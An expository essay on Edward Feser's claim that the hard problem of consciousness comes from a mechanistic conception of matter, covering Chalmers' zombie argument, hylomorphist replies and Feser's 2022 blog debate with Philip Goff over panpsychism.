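# Edward Feser on the hard problem of consciousness, zombies and panpsychism

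## How Feser traces the hard problem to a mechanistic idea of matter

Edward Feser is an American Catholic philosopher in the tradition of Aristotle and of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who built on Aristotle's account of nature. His publisher Ignatius Press lists him as Professor of Philosophy at Pasadena City College in California. His books include *Aristotle's Revenge* (2019), on the philosophy of physics and biology, and *Immortal Souls* (2024), on human nature. He also argues about consciousness on his blog, where *The problem with the "hard problem"* (2024) discusses Robert Lawrence Kuhn's survey of theories of consciousness.

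Feser holds that the "hard problem of consciousness" is a pseudo-problem. He thinks it arises because philosophers inherited a mechanistic idea of matter from their seventeenth-century predecessors, and that it would disappear if they gave that idea up.

### The problem Chalmers named

The name "hard problem" comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), he first set aside what he called the easy problems: how a brain discriminates between stimuli, brings information together, reports on its own states, directs attention, controls behaviour and passes between sleep and waking. He did not think they were trivial, and expected the details to take a century or two to work out. He called them easy because each concerns something the brain does, and finding the mechanism that does it is enough to explain it.

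The hard problem is why any of this comes with experience. Chalmers brought out the difference by comparing it with genetics. Someone who accepts that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but complains that nobody has explained how it is a gene, has misunderstood the word "gene". Someone who accepts a full account of how the brain sorts and reports information, and still asks why there is experience as well, has misunderstood nothing. (Chalmers' "zombies", imagined creatures that match us physically and feel nothing, press the same point.)

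*Qualia* are the felt qualities, such as the look of red or the smell of garlic, that philosophers usually ascribe to experiences. Feser suspects that philosophers have ascribed these qualities to the wrong thing.

### The diagnosis, worked through on an apple

We ordinarily think a red apple is red, sweet and crisp in the same way that it is round. Early modern philosophers instead distinguished primary qualities (size, shape and motion) from secondary ones (colour, sound, taste, smell, heat and cold). Feser traces the hard problem to the consequences of this distinction.

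1. Galileo, Descartes and their successors wanted a wholly mathematical science of nature, so they counted as real in matter only what mathematics can describe. The apple becomes a collection of colourless, tasteless particles in motion.
2. The apple still looks red, so the red has to go somewhere. They put it, as we experience it, in the mind of the person looking.
3. That person's brain is matter too. If matter has nothing like the red we see, the brain has nothing like it either.
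4. The mind has the red and the brain lacks it. The mind is therefore not the brain, or any other material thing.
5. Yet light from the apple plainly leads to the seeing of red, and the seeing leads a hand to reach out. How an immaterial mind takes part in this is now a mystery.

In *Problems for Goff's panpsychism* (2022), Feser credits Ralph Cudworth and Nicolas Malebranche with the step from colourless matter to an immaterial mind. These two seventeenth-century philosophers saw that the new distinction led to dualism, the view that the mind is something other than matter.

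John Locke's version of the distinction is subtler than a simple denial that apples are coloured. He held that colours are "nothing in the objects themselves but power to produce various sensations in us" (quoted in Pomona College's *History of Modern Philosophy Spring 2025*, 2025). On his view, something in the apple resembles the roundness you see, but nothing in it resembles the red. Later philosophers therefore distinguished two senses of "red". The apple is red if the word means a surface's tendency to reflect some wavelengths and absorb others, but if it means the look of red, nothing in the apple is like that.

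Feser thinks the refinement doesn't affect the argument, since on Locke's view nothing in the brain resembles the look of red either. He also uses it to identify an equivocation that he thinks scientists often commit. Feser (2009) describes neuroscientists who explain red in the sense of wavelengths and nerve signals and then suppose that they have explained red in the sense of the look.

The reasoning about colours also applies to bodily feelings. In *Make-believe matter* (2021) Feser lists the warmth of hot coffee in the throat, a twinge in the knee, an itch, and the discomfort of having eaten too much. We feel the warmth in the throat and the twinge in the knee. But if a knee is only particles with mathematical properties, the twinge is not really in the knee, just as the red is not really in the apple.

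### Why Feser thinks materialists are worse off than Descartes

Descartes could accept this because he believed in a second, immaterial substance that could hold whatever he had taken out of matter. Materialists, who hold that the physical facts are or settle all the facts, reject that substance but keep his conception of matter. In *Aristotle, Call Your Office*, a 2012 article for the magazine First Things, Feser argues that if matter lacks the qualities and only matter exists, then nothing has them. He concludes that a consistent materialist has to be an eliminativist, someone who denies that the qualities exist.

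A materialist might reply that science has explained nearly everything else in physical terms, so it will probably explain consciousness too. Feser compares this to a man who cleans his house by sweeping all the dirt under one rug, then cites his success in every other room as evidence that the same method will remove the dirt under the rug. His success elsewhere gives no reason to expect this, because it consisted of moving dirt under the rug. Chalmers makes a similar point in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, where he says that the physicists who explained heat and light quite reasonably put off explaining what warmth and light are like to experience. An explanation of consciousness can't put this off, because experience is what it has to explain.

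The argument is vulnerable where it places the red in the mind. Someone can think of a triangle without anything in them being triangular. A materialist can likewise say that seeing red is a brain state that represents the apple as red without itself being red. The absence of red from the brain would then not show whether seeing is material. *Chomsky on consciousness* (Feser 2022) summarises a podcast discussion in which the philosopher Keith Frankish takes roughly this view. He holds that we are aware of features of the world and of our reactions to them, and that there is no further private realm of qualia. One reply, drawn from the First Things argument, is that the represented redness, the look itself, now belongs to neither the apple nor the brain. That is a lot to accept, but Frankish seems willing to accept it, and the historical diagnosis does not by itself show that he is wrong to.

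In 2009, Feser listed four ways to avoid the problem: accepting dualism, rejecting matter as George Berkeley did, rejecting the qualities, or rejecting the mechanistic conception of matter, which is the option he chooses.

### What the mechanists displaced

The view they rejected was hylomorphism (Feser writes "hylemorphism"), which was devised by Aristotle and developed by the Scholastics, the philosophers of the medieval universities. It treats every natural thing as a compound of matter and form. Matter here means whatever can become one thing or another, and form makes it actually one of them. The same matter can take on different forms, as when a dog eats meat and the meat becomes part of the dog. A *substantial* form makes a thing a single thing of its kind, with powers that its parts lack on their own.

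Hylomorphists do not expect all matter to be fundamentally the same. In *Metaphysical taxidermy* (2020), Feser says that stones, plants and animals differ irreducibly in kind although all of them are wholly material. Hylomorphists also have no need to take colour or feeling out of matter, so for them a dog in pain is simply a material thing in pain. Descartes recognised only mathematical matter and the rational mind, and since he denied animals a rational mind, he concluded that they feel nothing.

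Feser is still a dualist of a sort, because he thinks the human intellect is immaterial. Closer to Truth's *Feser's Neo-Thomistic, Neo-Aristotelian, Common-Sense Dualism* explains that his reasons concern the universal and determinate content of concepts, not qualia. He regards sensation as entirely bodily.

If the hard problem comes from a mechanistic idea of matter, philosophers who lacked that idea should not have had the problem. Feser claims that ancient and medieval philosophers did not, except for Democritus, the Greek atomist of the fifth century BC, who had already reduced nature to atoms and void. In a surviving fragment, Democritus has the intellect say that colour and sweetness exist only by convention. The senses reply that the intellect got its evidence from them, so "Your victory is your own fall." This exception helps Feser's case, because the worry appears in antiquity together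 with the mechanistic idea of matter.

Historians also think this absence needs explaining. Wallace Matson asked in 1966 why the mind-body problem is not ancient, and Peter King asked the same about the medieval period in *Why isn't the mind-body problem medieval?* But *Thomist anthropology and the problem of causal interface* argues that Aquinas' account of the soul raises its own mind-body problem, about how something immaterial can move a body. That problem differs from the hard problem and concerns the intellect, which Feser still holds to be immaterial.

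The early modern history is messier than Feser's summary suggests. In a recent translation of *The Assayer* (1623), quoted in a reader's comment under Times Higher Education's review of *Galileo's Error*, Galileo writes that tastes, smells and colours "inhere only in the sensitive body". This places them in a living body rather than an immaterial mind, so the move to dualism fits Descartes and Malebranche better than Galileo. In a review of *Aristotle's Revenge*, Monte Ransome Johnson complains that Feser defines the mechanical world picture only by what it denies, attributes it to no one in particular and relies on an outdated kind of history.

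Johnson's complaint does little to weaken the argument about the apple, which needs only the claim that matter has nothing like colour as we see it. Many early modern thinkers said this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities in Early Modern Philosophy* reports no single canonical doctrine, but it closely links the distinction between primary and secondary qualities to new, non-Aristotelian theories of matter and perception. The negative definition is a bigger problem for the suggestion that anyone who gives up mechanism must go back to Aristotle.

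### Others who tell the same story

Thomas Nagel, an atheist and not a Thomist, gives almost the same history. In the passage of *Mind and Cosmos* that Feser quotes when discussing Nagel's critics, Nagel says the modern mind-body problem is a direct result of the scientific revolution, because Galileo and Descartes had to "leave out or subtract subjective appearances" to get their mathematical physics. Materialists then try to fit the mind back into a physical world that was defined to exclude it. Unlike Feser, Nagel wants to solve the problem with new concepts of the physical that nobody yet has. He thinks they may lead towards panpsychism, the view that consciousness is found throughout the physical world, or towards neutral monism, the view that mind and matter share a more basic nature.

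Noam Chomsky also calls the hard problem a pseudo-problem, but his first reason is linguistic. He thinks "What is it like to see red?" has the grammar of a question but no possible answer. Feser is unpersuaded, since one could answer by showing the questioner something red. They are closer on history. Chomsky points out that Isaac Newton gave up the mechanists' idea that matter works by push and pull, like clockwork, when he introduced a gravitational force he did not claim to explain. Modern thought thus dropped the mechanistic idea of matter but kept Descartes' idea of the mind. John Collins concludes in *We don't understand matter any better than mind* that there has been no mind-body problem since Newton, only gaps in our understanding of the mind.

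If physics dropped mechanical matter three centuries ago, that helps Feser but also creates a difficulty for him, because it is not obvious that mechanical matter still causes the hard problem. His best answer comes from Barry Dainton's book *Self*, which he quotes. Dainton says that physicists have changed the list of basic properties since Descartes' day but have not put anything experiential back on it. On this answer, the hard problem comes from leaving experience out of matter, whether or not matter is thought of as mechanical.

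Philosophers can agree on how the hard problem arose and still disagree on how to solve it. Bernardo Kastrup (2024), in *The true, hidden origin of the so-called 'Hard Problem of Consciousness'*, also traces the problem to an error in thinking, but he is an idealist, who holds that mind is the fundamental reality.

### Whether the origin of a problem discredits it

The fact that a problem arises only within a theory counts against the problem only if there is reason to drop the theory. Chemists could not ask how atoms bond until they believed in atoms, for example, but it was still a good question. Feser's reason for dropping the mechanistic idea of matter is that nobody ever discovered that matter is mechanistic. Physicists left colour out of their descriptions because they wanted equations, and leaving something out of a description does not remove it from the world. This seems right, but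 it only makes the mechanistic idea optional and doesn't show that it is false.

Moreover, Chalmers states the problem without mentioning Galileo or the colour of apples. His version rests on the gap between explaining what a system does and explaining why it has experience. Even if an apple really is red, as common sense supposes, one can still ask why a person experiences the red when a plant, which on Feser's own view feels nothing, also responds to the light.

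In his post on Chomsky, Feser says that the problem arises only if we follow Galileo in moving the qualities into the mind. In *Goff's gaffes* (2022), he says that it arises only if we assume that higher-level properties must reduce to lower-level ones. A philosopher could hold either assumption without the other. Feser can fairly say that the mechanists held both, but the story about the apple supports only the first, and he needs the second against Chalmers. Alex Moran, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the problem of consciousness is one case of a wider problem about what grounds qualities of any sort. If he is right, colour in the apple needs explaining as much as colour in the mind does.

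Feser therefore needs a workable alternative account of matter, and hylomorphism has to provide it. *Is the mind-body relationship mysterious?* (2019) gives some independent support for starting from living things, as Aristotle did. It criticises Nagel and Chomsky for asking how consciousness arises in matter rather than in organisms. But some scholars think the old concept of matter is beyond recovery, or was no better to begin with. Marleen Rozemond (2013), in *Pasnau on the material–immaterial divide in early modern philosophy*, argues that the early moderns drew the line between material and immaterial better than the medievals had. Myles Burnyeat (1992), in *Is an Aristotelian Philosophy of Mind Still Credible?*, argues that Aristotle conceived the physical side of a living thing in a way that no modern functionalist (someone who defines mental states by their causal role) could share.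 This supports Feser's claim that the concept changed, but Burnyeat concludes that we should junk Aristotle's philosophy of mind.

The hardest part is explaining what form does to the particles. A dog contains the same carbon and hydrogen as a lump of coal. If the dog's substantial form changes how those atoms behave, physiologists should in principle be able to detect the change. If it makes no detectable difference, Chalmers can ask why a body with the same atoms in the same arrangement could not lack the form, and therefore the feeling.

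## The zombie argument and what Feser takes from it

A zombie, in Chalmers' sense, would be a body that matched ours atom for atom but had no feeling. On his web page *zombies on the web*, he says that these zombies, unlike those in films, look and behave as we do, but "all is dark inside."

The zombie argument turns on whether zombies could have existed, perhaps in a world with other laws of nature. Hardly anyone thinks they actually exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* illustrates the issue with an image from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which God has made the whole physical universe and we ask whether he must do anything more for there to be pain in it. A materialist has to say no, because materialism holds that the physical facts already settle the facts about pain, but if zombies are possible, the answer is yes.

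### The argument, simple and refined

Let P be all the physical truths about the world, stated in the language of microphysics. Let Q be a truth about experience, such as that someone is in pain. The argument then runs:

1. P and not-Q is conceivable.
2. If P and not-Q is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If P and not-Q is possible, materialism is false.
4. So materialism is false.

Most of the dispute concerns the first two premises. People can loosely conceive of pi as a ratio of two whole numbers, which is impossible, so premise 2 needs a stricter sense of "conceivable". Chalmers counts something as conceivable only if ideal reasoning, without further observation, could not find a contradiction in it. That makes premise 1 harder to establish. To support it, he imagines replacing the neurons in a brain with tiny people who each do one neuron's job and communicate by phone. His argument requires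 only that it be an open question whether this system would lack consciousness. He then sees no reason why the question should be settled when neurons do the same work.

Premise 2 has a well-known difficulty even in the strict sense. Nobody can work out by reasoning alone that water is H2O, so it seems conceivable that water is not H2O. Yet if water is H2O, nothing else could have been water. Many materialists similarly think that pain is a brain state and could not have been anything else, even though only scientists could discover this.

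Chalmers answers with a "two-dimensional" version of the argument, which Sophie Allen sets out clearly in *Powers and the Hard Problem of Consciousness*. He assesses a description in two ways. He asks whether the world might have turned out to fit it, and whether things could have been different so as to fit it, given how the world did turn out. The clear liquid in the rivers might have turned out to be some other compound, XYZ, so the thought that water is not H2O corresponds to a possible world, though we misdescribe that world if we call its XYZ "water".

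Perhaps the zombie world is also a possible world that we misdescribe. The mistake can't be in Q, because whatever feels exactly like pain is pain, whereas XYZ can seem like water without being water. But it could be in P. Physicists tell us what mass does, such as resist acceleration, but perhaps not what it is in itself. In another world, something different might do the same job. All the equations would hold there, so P would seem to be true, but that world would copy only the structure of ours. According to Russellian monism, the thing that does the job of mass in our world also helps to make up consciousness. If so, a world without it might have no consciousness, though a full duplicate of our world would. Chalmers' argument does not exclude this view, so he concludes only that materialism is false or Russellian monism is true.

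Frank Jackson's knowledge argument usually accompanies the zombie argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* gives a version in which a woman called Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision from a black-and-white television. When she leaves and sees colours, she seems to learn what seeing them is like. If so, the physical facts were not all the facts. Jackson gave up the argument in the late 1990s. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he holds that someone could in principle deduce the redness of our reds from enough information about the physical world. Feser (2010) thinks Jackson had no good reason to change his mind.

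### What Feser accepts and what he refuses

In *Progressive dematerialization* (2014), Feser allows that the zombie and Mary arguments "draw blood against materialism". But he thinks they support dualism only if one accepts the materialist's idea of matter. P contains only what microphysicists describe. If there is more to matter than that, P's failure to settle Q shows that microphysics is incomplete, and experience may be one of the material things it omits.

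This is a fair reading of "physical" in the argument. Chalmers equates the physical with the structure and dynamics of microphysical processes, and he admits that physicists may leave out something about matter by making an exception for Russellian monism. This restriction to structure and dynamics also explains why Descartes' matter fits the argument so well. Feser (2019) points out in *Was Aquinas a property dualist?* that a human body made of such matter, with no mind added, would be a zombie.

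So Feser denies that the argument reveals a lasting gap between the material world and consciousness. Yet Feser (2013) offers the persistence of the qualia problem as evidence that animals differ in kind from plants. This is hard to reconcile with his view that the problem comes from a faulty definition of matter. If he is right about that, the problem's persistence is evidence about the definition and provides little evidence about animals.

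Anyone who accepts the zombie argument has to explain how people can talk about their experiences. Suppose a woman smells roasting coffee and says that she loves the smell. Her physically identical zombie twin says the same words. Physical causes account for everything bodies do in the zombie's world, so the same nerve signals produce the words in both twins. The woman's experience then seems to be epiphenomenal, meaning that it plays no part in producing her remark, and it is hard to see how she came to be talking about it.

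Chalmers replies that we are *acquainted* with our experiences. He holds that, in the right physical setting, simply having an experience is enough to make our thoughts about it and to justify our beliefs about it, even if the experience causes nothing. Robert Kirk, who argued in 1974 that zombies are possible, now thinks this reply fails. Attending to an experience, comparing it with another and remembering it are all processes in which changes cause other changes, and qualia that cause nothing could not take part. Those who think zombies are possible can avoid this objection by saying that experience does affect matter in our world, though it might not have. They then have to deny that physical causes are sufficient for what our bodies do.

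In *Against "neurobabble"* (2011), Feser traces the problem to the mechanists' assumption that all causes are efficient causes, which bring about changes as one billiard ball moves another. He thinks property dualists inherited both this assumption and the mechanists' idea of matter, and that hylomorphists can avoid the problem because a form is a different kind of cause.

### Consciousness as something the whole animal does

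In *The problem with the "hard problem"*, Feser proposes to dissolve the problem by starting from the whole organism. The whole dog, not its brain or its particles, smells meat and feels a thorn. Physicists and neuroscientists each describe only part of the dog.

Feser compares such a description to the blueprint of a house. A blueprint can be accurate and indispensable without having any paint or warmth in it. Someone who mistook it for the house would wonder how lines on paper could give rise to a warm red room. Feser thinks the hard problem comes from a similar mistake, in which philosophers treat an abstraction from the animal as the animal itself and then cannot find the feeling in it.

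He also draws on the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker, who criticise the idea of qualia in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*. They hold that we distinguish experiences by their objects and by the senses involved. Seeing a red apple differs from seeing a green one because red differs from green, and seeing an apple differs from smelling one because sight differs from smell. They see no need for an added "feel" that the brain must somehow produce.

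This works less well when the object and the sense stay the same but the experience seems to differ. Chalmers imagines an "invert", a physical duplicate of a normal person who experiences green where that person experiences red. Both look at the same apple and call it red. Bennett and Hacker would have to deny that this description makes sense. They may be right, but the blueprint gives no reason to think so.

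Bennett and Hacker's view also creates a problem for Feser's own verdict on zombies. In 2014 he treated qualia as real features of experience, bodily but irreducible. Bennett and Hacker reject qualia too quickly if he was right. But if they are right that there are no qualia, zombies can't differ from us by lacking them. Feser could restate the argument in terms of seeing and hurting, but he would then have to explain why a zombie doesn't see, even though it responds to light just as we do.

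Thomists have an old reason for calling sensation bodily, however. Feser (2011) contrasts Descartes, who put all consciousness in the immaterial mind, with Aquinas, who held that sensation and imagination are bodily processes. In the 2014 post, Feser explains this with a painting of an apple. The painting has the apple's colour and shape but not its weight or core. In a loose sense it has the apple's form without its matter, but it is still made of canvas and paint. Perception likewise takes in form without matter, but it happens in the eyes, nerves and brain, which are material.

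Feser argues that only the intellect is immaterial in the strict sense, because concepts are general in a way that no image is. The concept of a triangle applies to all triangles, while any picture of one shows a particular triangle. He adds that concepts can have a definite meaning, while any material representation is open to more than one interpretation. Thinking still depends on the brain in ordinary life, since we need images to think with. So Thomists expect brain activity to accompany both sensation and thought, and a zombie argument about the look of red would give them no reason to believe in an immaterial soul.

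Many philosophers will find "bodily but irreducible" a strange combination. *Could Sensation be a Bodily Act?* lists several who concluded that qualia do not reduce to brain properties, including Jaegwon Kim, a committed reductive materialist who did so reluctantly. Philosophers usually infer from this that qualia are not physical. Feser rejects the inference because he does not take "material" to mean "reducible to smaller parts".

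### Whether hylomorphism leaves room for zombies

If feeling is something a suitably organised body does, then a second body organised in the same way should feel too. William Jaworski (2018) develops this idea into a reply to Chalmers in *Hylomorphism and the Construct of Consciousness*. We can't assume that Feser agrees with this reply.

Jaworski calls form "structure" and understands it as an activity by which a living thing keeps its materials organised. He thinks seeing a tomato is also a structured activity. The eyes, muscles and brain each do something, and the person coordinates what they do while moving around the tomato. In his view, an account of the powers of the person and the tomato, the workings of their parts, and the coordination leaves nothing about seeing unexplained. He also holds that if particles are exactly alike physically, the things they compose are exactly alike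 in structure. A physical duplicate of you would therefore coordinate its parts as you do, and because seeing consists in that coordination, the duplicate would see too.

Jaworski accepts that zombies are conceivable in Chalmers' sense but rejects premise 2. He thinks that what is possible depends on the powers things actually have, which scientists largely have to discover, so people can reason carefully from their concepts and still describe something impossible. He says one way to do this is to confuse leaving something out of a thought with thinking of its absence. In an example he borrows from Eric Marcus, if you imagine a happy family without imagining their toes, you have not imagined a toeless family. Similarly, if you picture a body from the outside without picturing its experience, you have not pictured a body that lacks experience.

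Chalmers objects to any necessity that even ideal reasoning could not reveal. He thinks such necessities would be brute facts, and that philosophers believe in them only to save materialism. Jaworski replies that the necessities he proposes follow from a theory of powers that is not specifically about consciousness. The Engaged Thomist's *Some Thoughts on Chalmers's Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, a short blog post, similarly suggests that if possibility rests on the causal powers of actual things, as Aristotelians hold, then conceiving of zombies is at best preliminary evidence that they are possible.

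Chalmers could still ask why all this coordination feels like anything. Jaworski answers that anyone who asks this has already assumed that hylomorphism is false. He compares such a person to a vitalist who accepts the whole biological account of a plant but insists that it leaves out life. This is a reasonable defence, and Jaworski says he is not arguing that hylomorphism is true. But the reply gives an undecided reader no reason to believe that the coordination *is* the experience. He also admits that physicalists could use similar replies to Chalmers. If so, the reply depends less on form than one might expect.

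Alexander Carruth (2016), in *Powerful Qualities, Zombies and Inconceivability*, attacks premise 1 instead. He relies on C. B. Martin and John Heil's theory that every property is both a power and a quality, and that the two are identical. A ball's roundness, for example, is a quality, and it is also what enables the ball to roll. Chalmers' zombie is our physical duplicate, and physics describes what things do, so the zombie has all our powers. But it lacks the qualities of our experience. If powers and qualities are identical, this is a contradiction that we can find by reasoning alone.

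Feser counts Martin and Heil among today's neo-Aristotelians, but he would need more than their theory. Allen worries that a power's quality may differ in kind from the felt quality of an experience. Carruth agrees that most qualities are not felt, since otherwise everything would be conscious. Carruth must then explain why some qualities are felt and others are not, which is close to the question Chalmers started with.

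It is unclear whether Feser could accept that zombies are impossible. In a reply to the philosopher Elliott Sober, he says an Aristotelian could accept the slogan "no difference without a physical difference" for sensation, because it makes the micro-level physical facts necessary for the higher-level facts but not sufficient. This seems backwards. If two animals cannot differ in feeling without differing physically, then two animals that are physically alike must feel alike, so the physical facts are sufficient to fix the feeling. Feser may mean only that the physical facts do not explain the feeling. In that case he can agree with Jaworski, provided he takes "cannot" to mean more than "cannot under our laws of nature". But if he means that the physical facts do not fix the feeling, he has allowed for zombies.

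### Whether this is property dualism renamed

Feser and Chalmers both hold that experience is real, depends on the brain, and goes beyond anything physicists describe, so a critic may wonder how their views differ. Oderberg, although a hylomorphist himself, makes the difference harder to see. In *Hylemorphic Dualism*, he describes Chalmers' mental properties as irreducibly nonphysical but "wholly material in the broad sense", which is very nearly what Feser says about sensation.

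Feser answers that property dualists keep the mechanists' conception of matter and add a further layer of properties, while hylomorphists reject that conception altogether. In a 2019 post he tentatively calls Aquinas a property dualist "of a sort", but for a different reason. He suggests that Aquinas saw a human being as an immaterial substance with both bodily and non-bodily properties. Seeing counts as a bodily property, so this division has nothing to do with qualia.

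The answer identifies a real disagreement about matter in general. It does less to distinguish the two accounts of a dog in pain, both of which add something to what the physicist describes. It also doesn't obviously distinguish Feser from a strong emergentist, who thinks that new properties with their own causal powers appear when matter becomes complex enough. Feser would say that emergentists start with self-sufficient particles and try to get something new from them, whereas he thinks the parts of an animal cannot be properly understood apart from the whole. This order of explanation is different, but it doesn't settle whether the particles behave any differently.

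In *Against "neurobabble"*, Feser says that the soul is related to the body as a triangle's shape is to its ink, or as a word's meaning is to its letters, and that it does not push the body around. These comparisons have different consequences for zombies. A triangle's shape cannot be removed while the ink stays as it was, so if feeling is like shape, zombies are impossible. A materialist can agree, because the shape is just a matter of where the ink is. The same letters, however, could have meant something else, or nothing if waves had happened to leave them in the sand. If feeling is like meaning, it is irreducible, but a body could have every atom in place and feel nothing.

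A hylomorphist could say instead that form changes what the particles do. Jaworski's wording suggests this when he writes that someone throwing a baseball "imposes" coordination on nerves and muscles. A body without the form would then not move or speak as we do, so it would not be a zombie. Descartes similarly thought that a human body without a mind would not work properly. On the hylomorphist's view, consciousness would also affect what we do, so there would be no mystery about how we come to talk about it. But physical causes would no longer account for everything that bodies do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this appears to conflict with the evidence. Calling the form a formal cause does not remove that conflict.

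## Feser's objections to panpsychism and Goff's replies

Chalmers' zombie argument left Russellian monism as a way to keep consciousness in the physical world. Philip Goff, a philosopher at Durham University, develops it into a form of panpsychism in which even basic particles are conscious. In *Galileo's Error* (2019), he gives much the same account as Feser of how matter was conceived in the seventeenth century. Feser welcomed this account but rejected Goff's panpsychism, and the two argued about it on their blogs in July 2022.

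### From equations to conscious particles

The reasoning goes back to Bertrand Russell and the astronomer Arthur Eddington in the 1920s. It has four steps.

1. Physicists tell us what matter does. They define charge, for example, by attraction and repulsion. Goff, in *Putting Consciousness First*, compares doing physics to playing chess without knowing what the pieces are made of.
2. Something must have the structure that physicists describe. Presumably some property of an electron makes it repel other electrons, as a ball's roundness lets it roll.
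3. In one case we know what such a property is like. Eddington called the data of physics "pointer readings", and he thought he knew from the inside what lay behind the readings of his own brain, namely consciousness.
4. Nobody has a better candidate for the rest of matter, so the simplest guess is that it is consciousness there too. Moran, in *Grounding the Qualitative*, quotes Goff's image of a black-and-white outline. We have coloured in the brains, and Goff proposes to colour in everything else "with the same pen".

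Step 3 assumes that having a feeling tells you what the feeling is. The philosopher Michelle Liu offered some test sentences in a discussion with Goff (Stowell 2026, *Michelle Liu and Philip Goff*). You can sensibly say that you know what gold looks like but not what it really is. If you say that you know what an itch feels like but not what the feeling really is, you seem to contradict yourself. This supports step 3 as far as the feeling goes, but it doesn't show that the feeling is also what brain matter is in itself.

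Russellian monists need not accept step 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* distinguishes panpsychists, who think the properties underlying physical structure are themselves conscious, from panprotopsychists. Panprotopsychists think these properties are not conscious individually but make up an experience when enough of them are arranged in the right way, so consciousness might occur only in some animals. Eddington did not suppose that what lies behind the readings always has "the more specialized attributes of consciousness".

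In Goff's version of panpsychism, an electron's charge is literally a very simple form of consciousness, which physicists know only by its effects. He thinks the particles in a pair of socks are conscious, but not the pair itself.

### How far Feser agrees

Feser accepts the first two steps and had argued for them long before he wrote about Goff. In *Materialism subverts itself*, Feser (2019) uses them against materialists by asking whether matter has more to it than its mathematical structure.

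Epistemic structural realists think there is more to matter than the structure physics describes. The view is called epistemic because it limits what physicists can know. If it is true, "everything is material" means only that everything has a certain structure. Matter might also have qualia, as panpsychists and property dualists think, or Aristotelian forms. Ontic structural realists think there is nothing more to matter than structure, and James Ladyman and Don Ross defend a version of this view. On this view the physical world is a mathematical structure, and Feser thinks that makes it the kind of abstract object Plato believed in. If one adds that abstract objects exist only in minds, the result is idealism, or even pantheism if the mind is divine.

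The first half of this argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the title. A claim can leave room for panpsychism without becoming panpsychism, and some Russellian monists are physicalists who think the underlying properties are physical and not conscious. The second half concerns Ladyman and Ross, who deny that there is a clear line between abstract and concrete things. Feser calls that denial incoherent but leaves his argument for that to *Aristotle's Revenge*. The step to idealism also needs a premise about minds that many Platonists would reject. Still, Feser is right that we learn little from "everything is material" until a materialist explains what matter is apart from the equations.

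Feser disagrees with Goff at steps 3 and 4. He gave his objections in *Problems for Goff's panpsychism*, Goff replied on 12 July in *Are Roses Really Red?*, and Feser answered two days later in *Goff's gaffes*.

### Whether brains are a guide to other matter

Feser says he can hardly imagine a starker case of hasty generalisation than the step from brain matter to matter in general. Even if introspection shows what brain matter is in itself, brains are a minute part of the matter on Earth and, as far as we know, absent from the rest of the universe. They are also the most complex things in it. He thinks most matter is probably quite unlike them.

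Goff replied that Feser had overlooked his main argument, which is about simplicity. Panpsychists say that physical properties such as mass and charge *are* conscious properties, so they need only one basic kind of property. He thinks no simpler theory accounts for both consciousness and the findings of science, and that we should accept panpsychism unless there are data it can't account for.

He is right that this isn't a generalisation from a sample. As far as physicists can tell, the electrons in a brain are also no different from those in a stone, so it matters less that brains are unusual. But Feser can say that consciousness belongs to the whole animal, and that we can't infer anything from it about the animal's individual electrons. Taylor (2018) makes the related point in *Is Panpsychism Simple?* that it is a fallacy to infer that some of a thing's parts are conscious because the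 thing is.

Taylor also argues that simplicity counts against Goff, because panpsychists believe in kinds of experience that nobody else needs and in vastly more instances of experience. Goff had said that his view at least gives us partial knowledge of every material thing. Taylor compares this to insisting that there is a ball in an opaque box because, if there is, we know something about its contents.

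But Taylor compares panpsychism with panprotopsychism, so his paper doesn't show that Feser's view is simpler. Feser replied that a theory cannot be parsimonious if it solves a pseudo-problem. He compared Goff to someone who plans to kill Bob and then find a way to revive him, when the simpler plan is to leave Bob alone. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether the problem is a pseudo-problem. Goff's view has fewer basic kinds of property, since hylomorphists think that stones, plants and animals differ irreducibly, but Feser's requires us to believe in fewer things we didn't already believe in.

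### Whether an electron could feel

Feser also objects that nothing about a particle suggests that it feels. Animals that sense things also want things and move towards or away from them. Plants do not move in this way, which Aristotelians take as strong evidence that plants do not sense anything, and Feser thinks the case against electrons is stronger still. In his rejoinder he added that electrons have no sense organs, and that sentience would be pointless in something without appetites. He concludes that such things lack sentience, since nature does nothing in vain.

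Goff did not take this up in his reply, but his other work contains an answer. He never inferred from electrons' behavior that they are conscious. On his view, their consciousness is what pushes them apart, so it is not an extra that needs a purpose. He also expects it to be radically unlike ours, so he would not expect electrons to have eyes or appetites.

This protects panpsychism from Feser's evidence but exposes it to an objection from the philosopher Amy Kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she has argued that if the properties of particles are different enough from our experiences, we may have no reason to call them conscious. Feser's objection therefore doesn't refute panpsychism, but it leaves simplicity as almost the only reason to accept it.

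### Whether conscious particles would explain our consciousness

The combination problem is that, even if every particle in your brain has its own faint experience, it is unclear how they could add up to one person with a headache. William James suggested in 1890 that any group of conscious subjects could exist without a further subject made out of them. Goff illustrates the problem with a new sort of zombie, a body whose particles are all conscious although the person as a whole feels nothing. If ordinary zombies refute materialism, these seem to refute the idea that our consciousness is just the sum of our particles' consciousness. Goff argued in *Why Panpsychism doesn't Help Us Explain Consciousness* (2009) that panpsychists cannot explain the kind of consciousness we ordinarily believe in.

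Goff later suggested that the consciousness of particles has a further, unknown aspect that lets them combine. Taylor replied that this aspect is as mysterious as the properties proposed by panprotopsychists, whom Goff had criticised for introducing mystery.

Feser's objection would apply even if someone solved the combination problem. Goff allows that a whole can have properties that do not reduce to those of its parts, and cites the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright in support. An animal's consciousness could then be one of these irreducible properties, as Aristotelians believe, and the particles would not need to be conscious.

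Goff's position is less settled than Feser implies. In his 2021 replies to critics, Goff says that whether a brain has causal powers beyond those of its particles is an open empirical question. If it does, some predictions of the particles' movements based on particle physics alone would be wrong, even given complete knowledge of the particles. He thinks neuroscientists know too little to rule this out, since each pixel of a brain scan covers about 5.5 million neurons.

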